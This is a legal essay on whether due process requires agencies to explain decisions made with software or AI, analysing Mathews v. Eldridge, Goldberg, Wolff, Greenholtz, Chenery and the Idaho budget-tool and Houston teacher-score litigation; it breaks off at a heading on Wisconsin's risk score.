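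A sixty-year-old woman on food stamps loses her apartment, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the street. Federal law treats people as homeless even during a short stay in someone else's home, and a homeless person may get a larger allowance. A caseworker enters the facts, but the software does not classify her as homeless. The caseworker may have recorded the stay with her sister wrongly, which is a mistake about her that a hearing could correct. Or a programmer may have written a rule that excludes people who stay with relatives, which would be a new policy that the public should have had a chance to comment on. Colorado's programmers changed more than 900 rules while turning them into code, without a vote or public comment. The woman cannot tell which happened in her case, so she does not know which procedure to ask for.

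### The balancing test

George Eldridge had received federal disability benefits since 1968, originally for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, and he replied that he was no better. After obtaining reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, the agency wrote that his disability appeared to have ended because his diabetes was under control, his back no longer severely limited him, and emotional problems no longer kept him from all work. Eldridge answered that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, but the payments stopped. He could have asked for reconsideration and then a hearing, but a decision would have taken more than a year. He sued, claiming a right to a hearing before his benefits were cut off, which *Goldberg v. Kelly* had already secured for welfare recipients.

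He lost by six votes to two in the Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Justice Lewis Powell wrote that courts should consider three factors:

- the private interest that the government's action will affect;
- the risk of a wrongful loss under the existing procedure, and the probable value of additional or substitute safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that those safeguards would take.

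Powell considered Eldridge's interest weaker than a welfare recipient's, because disability benefits do not depend on poverty and a worker might have savings or other aid. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, called this speculative. Eldridge's lawyers had told the Court that the family had lost its house and furniture and was sleeping in one bed. On the risk of error, Powell thought most cases depended on doctors' written reports, which an oral hearing would do little to improve. The two sides offered reversal rates ranging from 3.3 to 58.6 per cent, depending on what they counted. Powell gave these rates limited weight because claimants could submit new evidence on appeal. He did not estimate the cost of hearings, writing only that it "would not be insubstantial".

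Eldridge already had much of what people now ask for when software cuts their benefits. He knew the grounds for ending his benefits, and the agency's procedure offered him a summary of the evidence and a chance to see his file. Justice Powell relied on these features in finding the procedure adequate. The case is therefore good authority for denying an early hearing to someone who knows why he is losing benefits, but much weaker authority for withholding the reasons.

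Judge Richard Posner has described the test as a way to minimise the sum of two costs, those of wrong decisions and those of procedure. His description leads to a simple inequality. Let *p₀* be the probability of a wrong decision now, *p₁* the probability with an extra safeguard, *L* the loss a wrong decision causes, and *C* the cost of the safeguard. The safeguard lowers the total when *p₁L + C* is less than *p₀L*, which is the same as:

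(*p₀* − *p₁*) × *L* > *C*

The Court has never adopted this formula, and some of what the Court weighs is hard to express in dollars. *L* can also be smaller than the amount of money at stake. Social Security repays people who win on appeal, so Powell counted only the harm of going without the money in the meantime.

### One claim or four thousand

Suppose an agency uses software to make 4,000 decisions a year, and 15 per cent of them are wrong. If every decision letter explained how the software reached its result, people would catch enough mistakes to cut the rate to 5 per cent. Each mistake costs its victim $10,000 that she will never recover. The agency would pay $1 million once to work out how to produce the explanations, plus $50 for each letter.

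| | One claimant | All 4,000 claimants, first year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected mistakes avoided | 0.1 | 400 |
| Value of avoiding them | $1,000 | $4,000,000 |
| Fixed cost | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Cost of letters | $50 | $200,000 |
| Total cost | $1,000,050 | $1,200,000 |

A judge who considers only the claimant in court would refuse to order explanations, because they would be worth $1,000 to that claimant and cost just over $1 million. Across the whole programme, they would be worth $4 million and cost $1.2 million, so a judge who considers the whole programme would order them. The explanations would be worth their cost in the first year for any programme with at least 1,053 decisions.

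Citron raised this objection in 2008 about experts who could testify on a system's code, whom she expected courts to refuse as too expensive. In older cases the cost of procedure recurred with every person. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), for example, the Supreme Court declined to give briefly suspended students a full hearing, because schools would have had to pay for one at every such suspension. But with software, an expert who finds a faulty rule has found it for everyone, and programmers can correct all later decisions almost for free. Citron adds that courts should discount future gains to their present value. In the hypothetical, a second year of correct decisions would be worth about $3.8 million at a discount rate of 5 per cent, against about $190,000 for letters.

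A class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, would bring all 4,000 claims before one judge. The judge must first certify the class, which requires the claims to have enough in common. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports that certification failed in a federal lawsuit over Michigan's automated unemployment-fraud system because the plaintiffs had been harmed in different ways, and only four people could continue. A related case in the state courts met fewer obstacles. People who all received the same uninformative letter have a better chance of certification, because one order requiring better letters would help them all.

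The Supreme Court's reasoning in 1976 suggests that a lone claimant should not need to bring a class action. Eldridge sued by himself, yet Powell counted the cost of offering hearings "in all cases" under a programme that was paying about 3.7 million people, and wrote that judges should assess the risk of error by "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". A court that counts costs across the whole programme should count the gains the same way. Ho and colleagues nonetheless call the balancing an inherently case-level exercise, and judges may well treat it as one. Citron's point is best read as a warning about how judges apply the test, because Powell's opinion does not require them to weigh programme-wide costs against one claimant's gains.

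The cost of a safeguard can also fall as technology changes. Parkin (2012), in *Adaptable Due Process*, follows New York's rules for freezing debtors' bank accounts through three lawsuits. In 1983 Cynthia McCahey lost access for four and a half months to an account that held only welfare money, which creditors had no right to take. A federal appeals court upheld the procedure in 1985, partly because debtors with advance warning might hide their assets. By 2000 some benefits arrived by direct deposit with an electronic tag, so a bank could easily see the money was exempt. One trial judge still felt bound by the 1985 ruling. In 2005 another judge weighed the factors again, in a case where Parkin represented the plaintiffs, and found the cost of checking "negligible". New York changed its law three years later.

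An agency can also raise the cost by buying a system that nobody can interpret when it could have bought an interpretable one. Powell did not discuss costs that an agency brings on itself. Judges have good reason to give them less weight, since otherwise agencies with the most opaque systems would have the strongest defence.

### Judge Friendly's list

Powell explained how to weigh a safeguard, but not which ones to consider. For those, lawyers often turn to "Some Kind of Hearing", a 1975 article by Judge Henry Friendly, which Powell cited. Its elements of a fair hearing, in their usual form and in rough order of importance, are:

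1. an unbiased tribunal;
2. notice of the proposed action and the grounds for it;
3. a chance to argue against the action;
4. the right to present evidence and call witnesses;
5. the right to know the opposing evidence;
6. the right to cross-examine opposing witnesses;
7. a decision based only on the evidence presented;
8. the opportunity to have a lawyer;
9. a record of the evidence;
10. written findings of fact and reasons.

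Goodman (2024), in *AI, Can You Hear Me?*, writes that decisions produced with AI appear to violate all but one or two of these principles. People may still receive notice, though it can be incomprehensible, and submit evidence. But they cannot meaningfully cross-examine, learn the opposing evidence or find out the true reasoning behind the decision.

Goodman's charge goes too far as a claim about automated decisions in general. Friendly was describing a whole proceeding, and an agency that lets a model propose a cut can still provide a neutral hearing officer, admit lawyers and keep a record. If the software applies a fixed rule, the agency can also state the grounds. The charge is strongest against opaque models, and for the elements that depend on someone knowing why the model produced its output. A claimant can question the nurse who filled in her assessment, but she would need an expert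 to examine the model, and Citron expected courts to refuse that expense.

A missing element does not by itself make a proceeding unconstitutional. Courts use the balancing test to decide which elements on the list a case requires. Friendly also worried about cost, and Powell cited him when warning that money spent on protecting people who turn out to be ineligible may come "out of the pockets of the deserving".

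### Testing the system instead of explaining the decision

The error rates in the inequality are unknown until someone measures them. Ho and colleagues therefore argue that an agency that adopts AI for public benefits without testing it probably violates procedural due process. They add that testing protects people directly, because it can stop an agency from adopting a system that makes more mistakes than its staff do. They build on the law professor Jerry Mashaw, who argued in 1974 that managing the quality of all decisions improves accuracy more than individual appeals do. Appeals correct only the cases of people who bring them. Human decisions are also an unreliable benchmark, since nearly half of food assistance denials in 2023 were improper or came without adequate notice.

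Under their proposal, an agency first measures how accurate its existing staff are. It then tests the software as strictly as the stakes require and keeps testing after launch. A program that turns scanned forms into text might need only a benchmark test and occasional spot checks. Software that decides claims on its own would need tests for bias, field experiments, continuous monitoring and regular human review. An earlier essay by Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024), *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, recommends that agencies regularly set aside a random sample of outputs for people to check. It argues that process should match risk, and so opposes giving everyone the same fixed set of rights whenever an agency uses AI.

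The US tax agency's experience shows that such testing is practical. In the 1970s, congressional auditors telephoned its help line with test questions and found about 87 per cent of the answers correct. The agency later began making its own test calls and reported about 90 per cent accuracy in 2023. When it tried out software to guide its staff in 1989, auditors found that nobody had checked whether the staff were using it, or using it properly. The White House budget office refused to pay for more until the agency had done further tests.

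Powell's opinion gives this approach some support, since he allowed for "substitute" safeguards and told judges to look at the generality of cases. But he also quoted Justice Felix Frankfurter, who described the essence of due process as "notice of the case against him and opportunity to meet it", and testing gives the person who loses neither of these.

Suppose the hypothetical agency gives no reasons for its decisions, but tests and repairs its software until only 5 per cent of them are wrong, which is still 200 mistakes a year. If reviewers check a random sample of 400 decisions, they will find about 20 of the mistakes. Roughly 180 will remain among the other 3,600 decisions, and nobody will know which they are. A woman whose decision is among the 180 cannot find out which fact was wrong or bring evidence against it. If she gets a hearing, an official can truthfully tell her that the system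 is right 95 per cent of the time, and she will have no way to answer, even though that rate is not evidence about her case.

Testing also requires a correct answer to compare with. Tax questions usually have one, though the auditors admitted that no one knew what a representative set of questions would be. A care budget has no correct answer, and comparing the formula's budgets with past spending would mostly check that the formula reproduced the data used to build it. Claimants would also have to trust the agency to run honest tests and publish the results.

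Ho and colleagues acknowledge that due process protects dignity, transparency and trust as well as accuracy, and they do not propose abolishing notices or hearings. They criticize the judges in the Michigan litigation for studying the wording of notices while neglecting how officials had designed and supervised the system. Testing is hard to oppose when it supplements individual reasons.

Good testing, however, weakens the cost-benefit case for giving those reasons. In the hypothetical, each percentage point of error costs claimants $400,000 a year, so explanations that cost $1.2 million must cut the error rate by more than three points to save more than they cost in the first year. That is easy when the rate is 15 per cent. If testing has lowered it to 5 per cent, explanations would have to prevent more than three-fifths of the remaining errors, and below 3 per cent they could not cover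 their cost that year even if they prevented every error. If accuracy is the only purpose of giving reasons, an agency with good enough software owes none to the people whose cases it decides wrongly, so a duty to give them reasons would need another basis.

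## Whether due process requires reasons at all

Giving reasons does more than reduce mistakes. In the late 1960s, welfare officials in New York cut off Juan DeJesus because he had refused counselling and rehabilitation for drug addiction. DeJesus said he did not use drugs. He became one of twenty plaintiffs in the lawsuit that led to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), and officials restored his payments the day after he filed his complaint, apparently without settling whether he was an addict. If he was telling the truth, their explanation was wrong, but it was still worth having, for reasons that support a duty to explain in different ways.

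### Four jobs that reasons do

The explanation allowed DeJesus to respond, for example with a doctor's report showing that he was not an addict. A bare notice would have left him guessing whether the problem was his income, his address or something else. Justice William Brennan, who wrote for the Court, relied on a principle from a 1959 case that when the government seriously injures someone based on factual findings, it must disclose its evidence so that the person can show it is untrue. People can use reasons in this way only if they receive them before the decision is final.

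A judge could also ask whether the law let officials cut someone off for refusing treatment. An error rate can't settle that question, because software can match past decisions almost perfectly while relying on a ground that the law forbids. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* argues that government action must be comprehensible to be accountable, because outsiders cannot review, contest or sanction what they cannot understand.

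Writing a reason down can also affect the official. A caseworker who has to write "refused treatment for addiction" may notice that nothing in the file shows an addiction. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in "Giving Reasons" (1995) that a reason is more general than the decision it supports, so whoever gives one commits, at least provisionally, to deciding similar cases the same way. If the city went on paying a neighbour who had also refused treatment, DeJesus could point to the inconsistency. Officials can evade these constraints by deciding first and finding a respectable reason afterwards, so requiring reasons works best when officials expect somebody to check them.

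Finally, giving a person an explanation shows respect, because it treats them as someone who might have an answer. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri 2026) draws on the psychologist Tom Tyler's finding that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when authorities explain them intelligibly. That finding offers limited support, since a plausible but false explanation might win acceptance just as well. A better argument is that the city wrongs DeJesus if it takes his income and refuses to tell him why, whether or not he could have changed the decision.

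Respect is the weakest of the four arguments for a constitutional duty to give reasons. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote in 1951 that notice and a chance to answer create "the feeling, so important to a popular government, that justice has been done". But in a 1979 parole case the majority said that the function of process in fact-finding is to minimise the risk of wrong decisions. An agency with very accurate software would find the arguments about contest and legal review harder to rebut, because a low error rate answers neither.

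### What the Supreme Court has required

New York City was already giving reasons when *Goldberg* reached the Court. Officials sent a letter and offered a meeting with a caseworker, and Brennan found nothing wrong with the content of the notice. The city lost because recipients could not appear in person before the official who made the decision or cross-examine witnesses against them.

Brennan nonetheless described two duties to explain. Before cutting off payments, officials must send notice "detailing the reasons", so that recipients can challenge mistaken facts or misapplied rules. DeJesus disputed a fact, while another plaintiff, Altagracia Guzman, disputed how a rule applied to her. The department had threatened to stop Guzman's payments for not helping it sue her estranged husband, and she said the policy did not cover her case. After the hearing, the decision-maker should state the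 reasons and indicate the evidence, to show that the decision rested on the law and on what came out at the hearing. Brennan did not ask for a full opinion, which would mainly help courts and guide later decisions, because recipients could still have a complete hearing afterwards.

Justice Hugo Black complained in dissent that nothing in this balancing of interests indicated "what tomorrow's balance will be", and the balance did later shift. *Goldberg* is also weaker authority than it looks for forcing a reluctant agency to explain its decisions, because New York already explained its own.

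The stronger authority is *Wolff v. McDonnell* (1974), where the U.S. Supreme Court made prison officials start giving written reasons. Nebraska's prisons punished serious misconduct by taking away "good time", the credits that shorten a sentence. Staff told an inmate about the charge orally and read him the report at the hearing, but there was no sign that he ever got a written explanation of the result. Justice Byron White's majority opinion refused most of what the inmates wanted, including the rights to cross-examine witnesses and to have a lawyer, and left officials wide discretion to refuse the inmates' witnesses. But it required written notice at least 24 hours before the hearing and a written statement of the evidence and reasons afterward.

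White gave three grounds for requiring the written statement. A parole board might later misunderstand what the inmate had done, officials who expect scrutiny will act more fairly, and an inmate without a record is badly placed to defend himself. Officials may leave out evidence for safety if they note the omission. White could not see how written reasons would disrupt a prison, so he required them while rejecting more expensive and dangerous safeguards. That helps people who want reasons from ordinary agencies, which have no comparable security problems. It helps less when an agency's software cannot produce a reason, a problem White had no occasion to consider.

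Officials can give their reasons for smaller rulings later. Massachusetts officials had refused to call witnesses that an inmate, John Real, requested, and the state's highest court found a violation because the hearing record did not explain the refusal. The U.S. Supreme Court took up the case in *Ponte v. Real* (1985) because that ruling seemed to go further than *Wolff*. It held that officials must explain such a refusal at some point, but may wait until the inmate sues and explain it in court. This weakens the requirement, since officials who explain themselves only after a lawsuit have more time to think of a good reason.

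A parole board can satisfy due process with little explanation. In *Greenholtz v. Nebraska Penal Inmates* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a state statute that required the parole board to release eligible inmates unless it found one of four grounds for keeping them in. The Court accepted that this wording gave inmates some constitutional protection. An appeals court had ordered the board to hold a formal hearing for every eligible inmate and to summarise its evidence whenever it refused parole. Chief Justice Warren Burger rejected both requirements, writing that it was enough for the board to tell an inmate "in what respects he falls short of qualifying for parole". He thought that a summary of evidence would make the process more like an adversarial trial, and he described the parole decision as "an experienced prediction based on a host of variables".

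An agency that uses a predictive model will want to quote that last phrase, which would describe a risk score quite well. But Burger approved a system in which the board told inmates where they fell short. The appeals court had also held that the board could not stop giving the explanations it already provided, and Justice Thurgood Marshall pointed out that the board had not challenged that part of the ruling. So *Greenholtz* establishes that a brief reason can be enough, but leaves open whether a parole board may give none.

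Marshall, dissenting in part with two other justices, wanted the board to disclose the essential facts as well. The board's form had advised one inmate to join a self-improvement programme when he was already in every one available. Marshall also listed errors from other prisons. In one case, a man lost his chance of parole because his file wrongly recorded that he had used a gun. These examples are good evidence that a general reason protects an inmate only weakly when his file is unreliable. They also show that a general reason is still better than none, because an inmate told to join a programme can at least reply that he has already joined it.

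The most recent of the leading cases concerned Ohio's highest-security prison. Inmates there had almost no human contact, a light stayed on in their cells all day and night, and they exercised for an hour a day in a small indoor room. Placement was indefinite and made inmates ineligible for parole. A federal trial judge ordered the state to give a "detailed and specific" statement, free of boilerplate, of all the grounds for sending someone there. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that order in *Wilkinson v. Austin* (2005).

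Justice Anthony Kennedy held that Ohio's own policy satisfied due process. It gave inmates notice of the facts behind a proposed transfer, a chance to rebut them, and a short statement of reasons if officials recommended the transfer. In his view, the statement guarded against arbitrary decisions and gave the inmate something to object to at the next level of review, while the notice protected inmates whom officials had mistaken for someone else. Prison lawyers now cite the case for a lighter standard. The *Brief in Opposition, Adams v. Arnold* (2025) argues that moving an inmate to administrative segregation requires only informal process, and that fuller procedures are reserved for heavier losses, such as the loss of good-time credits.

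*Wilkinson* allows a notice to be brief, but Ohio's notice still had to give the facts about the particular inmate. An agency that reads the case as allowing form letters overlooks this requirement. The comment about Nicholas Bessey's level in his letter from Nebraska gave him no fact he could dispute.

None of these cases approved a scheme that left a person with a protected interest unaware of the reasons for a decision. The Court has allowed that where there is no protected interest. In 1981 it held that Connecticut's pardons board did not have to explain its refusal to shorten the sentence of a man serving life for murder, because state law gave him no entitlement to a shorter one.

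### The separate rule in *Chenery*

American lawyers often cite another case, *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), for the duty to give reasons. The managers of a utility company had bought its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission was considering plans to reorganise it. The commission found no fraud, but it refused to let those shares convert into stock in the new company because, it said, earlier court decisions forbade people in a position of trust from making such purchases. The U.S. Supreme Court found no such rule in those decisions. The commission's lawyers then argued that its long experience with reorganisations justified the order anyway. Justice Frankfurter replied that a court must judge an agency's order on the grounds the agency relied on when it acted, and the commission had not relied on its experience.

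The managers knew why they had lost, because the commission had written an opinion. They complained that its reason was legally wrong. In the cases above, due process requires the agency to tell the affected person enough to answer, whereas *Chenery* requires it to give a reviewing court its actual grounds. An agency can therefore comply with one rule and break the other. If it promptly tells a woman why it is stopping her benefit, but the ground is unlawful, she has had notice and the decision still cannot stand. If it records a sound ground in an internal file and shows it to her only after she sues, a court may be able to review the decision, but she has lost the chance to answer in time.

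*Chenery* also guarantees less than people sometimes expect. Frankfurter wrote that the Court was not asking agencies to justify themselves with "artistic refinement". When the case went back, the commission ruled against the managers again, this time relying on its own experience. The Supreme Court upheld that result in 1947, in a second *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* decision.

Scholars disagree about where the rule comes from. The law professor Kevin Stack, in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* (2007), traces it to the constitutional limits on Congress's power to delegate its authority, which would make it a constitutional rule but not part of due process. *Chenery Unmasked* calls it judge-made law that is "not constitutionally compelled" and that courts should relax. The Supreme Court has since relaxed it a little. In 2025 the Food and Drug Administration did not contest that it had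 changed its position on e-cigarette companies' marketing plans, but argued that considering the plans would not have altered its decision. According to The Regulatory Review's *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (2025), the Court said that judges need not always send such cases back, for instance when the error had no bearing on the procedure or substance of the decision. The Court added that an agency does not necessarily avoid having a case sent back by showing that it would have reached the same result.

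Under *Chenery*, a federal agency could not act on an unexplained automated score and leave its lawyers to come up with a justification later in court. *Chenery* does not bind state agencies, which follow their own states' administrative law. Bessey and others who depend on state-run programmes therefore need the due process argument more than people who deal with federal agencies do.

### Deciders who explain nothing

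American courts take away liberty and property without giving reasons. A jury can send someone to prison for life with a one-word verdict. Trial judges rule on objections with "sustained" or "overruled" and deny motions in a sentence. Appeals courts sometimes uphold a judgment without an opinion, and the Supreme Court turns away thousands of petitions a year, nearly always without comment. Schauer's *Thinking Like a Lawyer* has a section titled "The Declining Frequency of Opinions". If due process allows courts to take away a person's freedom without explanation, it is hard to see why it should require a welfare office to explain a smaller loss.

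The jury is the hardest example for the view that due process requires reasons, because it gives none. Its defenders can say that the defendant learns the charge before trial, hears all the evidence in open court and can question the witnesses. The judge also tells the jurors what the prosecution must prove, so a verdict of "guilty" of burglary means that they found every element of burglary proved. Another judge can then review whether the evidence was strong enough for any reasonable jury to find that. A budget figure from a model doesn't reflect findings on a list of questions like this.

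This reply accounts for two of the four purposes of giving reasons, since the defendant has been able to contest the case and a court can review the result to some extent. It doesn't account for discipline or respect, because nobody learns which witness the jurors believed, and courts generally refuse to ask them. The law tolerates this because of the jury's special standing, which an agency lacks.

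A trial judge's unexplained ruling is easier to defend than an agency's. When a judge sustains a hearsay objection, the lawyer who made it knows why. Frankfurter also noted in *Chenery* that an appeals court should uphold a trial court's correct result even if the judge gave a wrong reason for it. Sending the case back would be wasteful, because the appeals court can supply the right legal ground itself. It cannot do that for an agency when Congress has left the judgment to the agency alone, so it needs to know what the agency's judgment was.

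That explains why judges may be brief about points of law, but it does not cover their discretionary choices. In *Greenholtz*, Burger compared the parole board to a judge deciding whether to grant probation, a decision that the Constitution had never required judges to explain in more detail than the board did. Federal judges must now state their reasons for a sentence, but only because Congress passed a statute in 1984. So judges could long make at least one serious decision about liberty without much explanation, and the replies above justify this only partly. A defendant at sentencing has had the substantial protection of a full trial or has pleaded guilty, but he does not learn from either why he got ten years instead of five.

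Appeals decided without opinions weaken step 3 the least. The trial court, not the appeals court, took something from the person, and it did so after proceedings in which he learned the case against him. Due process does not guarantee an appeal. An unexplained ruling is unsatisfying to someone who raised a new and serious argument, but he can still read the original decision. By the same logic, an agency could fairly argue for using software that doesn't explain its choices to select which decisions get a second look, if those decisions already came with reasons. It could not make that argument for software that makes the original decision.

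These examples show that fair procedure does not always require a decision-maker to explain the result. They are consistent with requiring that a person learn the case against them in time to answer it, since criminal defendants learn the charge even though jurors never explain the verdict. They also suggest why written reasons matter so much in agency decisions. A trial presents the evidence in public and limits what the decider may consider. In most benefit programmes the person sees only a letter, so if the letter omits the grounds, nothing else in the process supplies them. An agency that offered something close to a trial before every benefit cut could argue that it need not also explain the result, though Brennan asked for a statement of reasons even after a hearing with live witnesses.

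### A narrower step 3

The third step of the argument holds for American constitutional law if it says the following. When a government agency takes a protected interest from a particular person because of facts it believes about that person, it owes that person two explanations:

1. Before the loss takes effect, and in time for an answer, it must tell the person which rule it is applying and which facts bring the case within that rule.
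2. When it decides against the person, it must give a short written statement of its actual grounds and the main evidence for them.

The duty in the first item is well established, except in emergencies, when the explanation and hearing may follow the loss. The second is settled for welfare payments and good-time credits. For other losses it depends on the balancing test from *Mathews*, and *Greenholtz* suggests that when the agency is predicting someone's conduct, it may leave out the evidence if it says where the person falls short. Security can justify further omissions. The Supreme Court has never decided whether a first-time applicant for a benefit has a protected interest.

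For the reason Holmes gave in the Denver tax case, neither item requires an agency to justify the rule itself, but the agency does have to disclose it. Brennan wanted recipients to be able to show that officials had misapplied a policy to their case, which they cannot do without seeing the policy. If Bessey has the protected interest he claims, Nebraska has to tell him which answers on his assessment put him in his group and how being in that group led to his smaller budget.

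## What courts have demanded of algorithms

Few judges have had to apply these rules to software, and most of those who have were trial judges, whose decisions do not bind other judges. The fullest treatment comes from an Idaho case, in which budget cuts in 2011 led to a major ruling in 2016. Anyone could check Idaho's formula with a calculator, so the case shows how much can go wrong even with a simple algorithm.

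### Idaho's budget tool

About 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities took part in the Idaho programme. Once a year an assessor met each of them, usually with a relative or guardian, and filled in a form of about six pages. For toileting, the choices were independent, supervision, assistance or total support. The assessor copied the answers into a spreadsheet, which added or subtracted a dollar amount for each one to calculate a final budget.

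Officials had built the tool from 3,512 participant records for 2009 and 2010, and most of the records turned out to be useless. They threw out about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Of the rest, 643 carried Medicaid numbers that matched nothing in the state's systems, and one gave a participant a budget of $24 million. Analysts loaded 998 records into their statistical software, which could use 733, about a fifth of the original number. (Judge Lynn Winmill, who heard the case, put the loss at 66 per cent, apparently counting only from the records that survived the first cull.)

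The state answered that 733 records were still a statistically significant sample. A large enough sample limits chance variation, but it doesn't correct for differences between the records that dropped out and those that stayed. There was some sign of such differences, because the state's own analyst found the region around Caldwell under-represented and blamed a change in record-keeping there. Winmill thought so many known errors pointed to unknown ones and to a lack of quality control.

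Idaho did not find out how well the tool worked. Officials knew they should recalculate it every year but had not done so, and they had never counted the people whose budgets were too low. A programme manager estimated that about 15 per cent of budgets might have to rise to meet people's needs, while an analyst put the figure at up to 10 per cent. On either estimate, hundreds of people could have had too little. The state pointed out that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed, but that average does not show whether people whose needs the tool had underestimated had enough.

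For a time, participants could have an official reconsider the tool's figure. Idaho abolished this review even though 62 per cent of reconsidered budgets went up. The tool's overall error rate was probably well below 62 per cent, since people with implausible budgets had the most reason to ask, and some reviewers may have been generous.

Few participants could manage the appeal that remained. A programme manager reviewed the file first and could raise a budget only if "health and safety" required it, a standard the legislature had imposed in 2011 and nobody had defined. If she refused, the state told the participant but did not explain why. The next stage was a hearing, but hearing officers could not change a budget. Preparing a case meant collecting medical reports and finding witnesses for a hearing that usually took two to four hours, and 859 participants had neither a legal guardian nor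 a close relative at home. When the plaintiffs' lawyers asked what the state did to make sure these participants' appeals got filed, the programme manager answered, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

Budgets also depended on a commercial test, the Scales of Independent Behavior–Revised. The assessor worked through a booklet of about 20 pages, marking how well the person could, for example, copy a circle or ask for food to be passed, and then transferred the scores to worksheets by hand. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at the questions and answers but not copy them, and the state would not let anyone use the booklet at a hearing. The publisher, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, said that copying would reduce its sales and let people prepare for the test.

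### What Winmill ordered

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Idaho, held in 2015 that the participants had a property interest in their benefits. In March 2016 Winmill applied the *Mathews* test to the rest of the system. He held that the state had to define "health and safety" in writing and give its reasons when it refused to raise a budget. Before confirming a cut, it had to get a competent person to commit to helping the participant appeal.

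Participants also had to be able to present the relevant parts of the booklet at a hearing, because otherwise they could not prove a scoring error. Winmill took the publisher's worry seriously, but he thought the state could address most of it by releasing only the scoring pages and worksheets, under a court order restricting their use.

He also held that the tool itself was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of property, in violation of due process. He did not say whether this violation was procedural or substantive, and it looks like some of both. He did not ban the tool, but gave the state 90 days to produce a plan to improve it and test it regularly, adding that he was "not requiring perfection". According to its programme manager, the state had always intended to test the tool but had stopped on legal advice because of the lawsuit.

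The remedy fits the distinction Justice Holmes drew in the Denver tax case. The participants challenged the weights together in a class action and won an order to correct them for everyone. No participant got an individual hearing on the weights.

Winmill also rejected the state's notice letter, for the third time. The notice attached copies of the assessment and the calculation, but these alone did not explain why a participant's total was lower than the previous year's. The new draft added boxes for the reasons, including one for the assessor to tick if she had "observed or verified" a change. If she lowered a man's score for dressing because of something another person had told her, she could tick that box and write nothing, and he would not know why the state thought he now dressed himself better. Winmill wanted separate boxes for observing and verifying, with a written explanation whenever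 the assessor had relied on something other than her own observation. Both sides accepted that the state did not have to attach the evidence itself.

Secrecy was therefore only part of the problem in Idaho. Under a partial settlement, the state agreed to let participants and the public inspect and copy its budget methods. But even a full and accurate explanation of the original formula would have told people how a tool built from a fifth of the records had calculated their budgets. The disclosure was still useful, because the plaintiffs' lawyers and their expert used the state's records to show how bad the tool was. This took years, and Winmill awarded the lawyers $400,234.26 in interim fees, partly for investigating the tool.

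In 2023, more than a decade after the lawsuit began, the judge again sided with the participants, this time in a dispute over whether they could see the confidential manual for a newer assessment.

### Houston's teacher scores

In Houston, the main problem was secrecy. From 2011 to 2015, the school district rated teachers partly by a score from the software company SAS. The score compared the growth in their students' test results with the state average. The software divided each score by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, to produce an index with five bands, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017).

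| Index | Students' growth compared with the state average |
|---|---|
| 2 or more | Well above |
| 1 to just under 2 | Above |
| −1 to just under 1 | No detectable difference |
| −2 to just under −1 | Below |
| Less than −2 | Well below |

The teachers' expert pointed out that an index of −2.01 is not meaningfully different from one of −1.99, but the two fell in different bands. The bottom band mattered most because the district treated teachers in it as ineffective and aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of them. Over three school years it got rid of 20.3, 24.4 and 25.0 per cent.

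Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith accepted that most of the teachers had property interests in their jobs. He then applied a 1970 standard from the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, which requires a school that dismisses a teacher to state the cause "in sufficient detail so as to enable him to show any error". Houston's teachers could not show errors in their scores because SAS kept its algorithms and source code secret even from the district, which never audited the scores. The district conceded that a teacher could not reproduce her own score. The teachers' expert tried and failed, despite having far greater access to the code.

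A second difficulty was that the scores depended on one another. The district had told teachers that it could not recalculate one score alone. It would have to pay to rerun the whole analysis, and correcting one teacher's score might change everyone else's. Smith called this "house-of-cards fragility". To be sure that her own score was right, a teacher would need the data behind all the others, so even her complete file from the vendor would not have been enough.

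The closest precedent was *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (5th Cir. 1982). Two air traffic controllers lost their jobs after laboratory tests found traces of cocaine in their urine, and the samples were later destroyed. The controllers received a description of the laboratory's methods and were able to question its director. The Fifth Circuit held that this was not enough, because the tests were the only real evidence against the controllers, who could not repeat them. Houston had likewise given its teachers general descriptions of the scoring method and lists of the students whose results counted. In Smith's view the teachers had the stronger claim, because nobody seriously disputes that a laboratory can detect cocaine, while scholars were still arguing about whether software can measure good teaching.

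The analogy also limits what the teachers won. The controllers wanted to repeat a test, and Smith defined accuracy just as narrowly, as whether the software had correctly applied SAS's own method to the right data. He treated whether the score measured good teaching as a separate question of substantive due process. On his reasoning, a teacher with full access might have confirmed that her −2.01 was correct without learning anything about what she had done wrong in the classroom.

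The district argued that the Constitution did not entitle teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its trade secrets. Smith agreed, but he held that the trade secrets did not entitle the district to violate its employees' rights either. The proper remedy in such a case, he wrote, is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". Winmill had found a way to open a company's test booklet to the people it affected, whereas Smith left the company alone and put the burden on the district, which could find a method that teachers could check or stop dismissing people based on a secret one.

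The teachers lost all their other claims. Their substantive due process claim required them to show that no rational official could think the scores would help put effective teachers in classrooms. Their own expert had agreed that there was pretty good evidence that the scores correlated with effectiveness, if effectiveness means raising test results. Smith concluded that the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". He also rejected the claim that the policy was too vague, because teachers knew they could lose their jobs over a low score, and an equal protection claim about an alleged practice of making principals' classroom ratings match the scores.

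Smith's opinion is weaker authority than people sometimes assume, because he only refused to dismiss the procedural claim before trial, and the case settled without one. The district had ended its contract with SAS in 2016. In the settlement, reached later in 2017, it promised not to fire teachers based on value-added scores as long as the scores remained unverifiable, and it paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs.

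### The risk score that Wisconsin allowed

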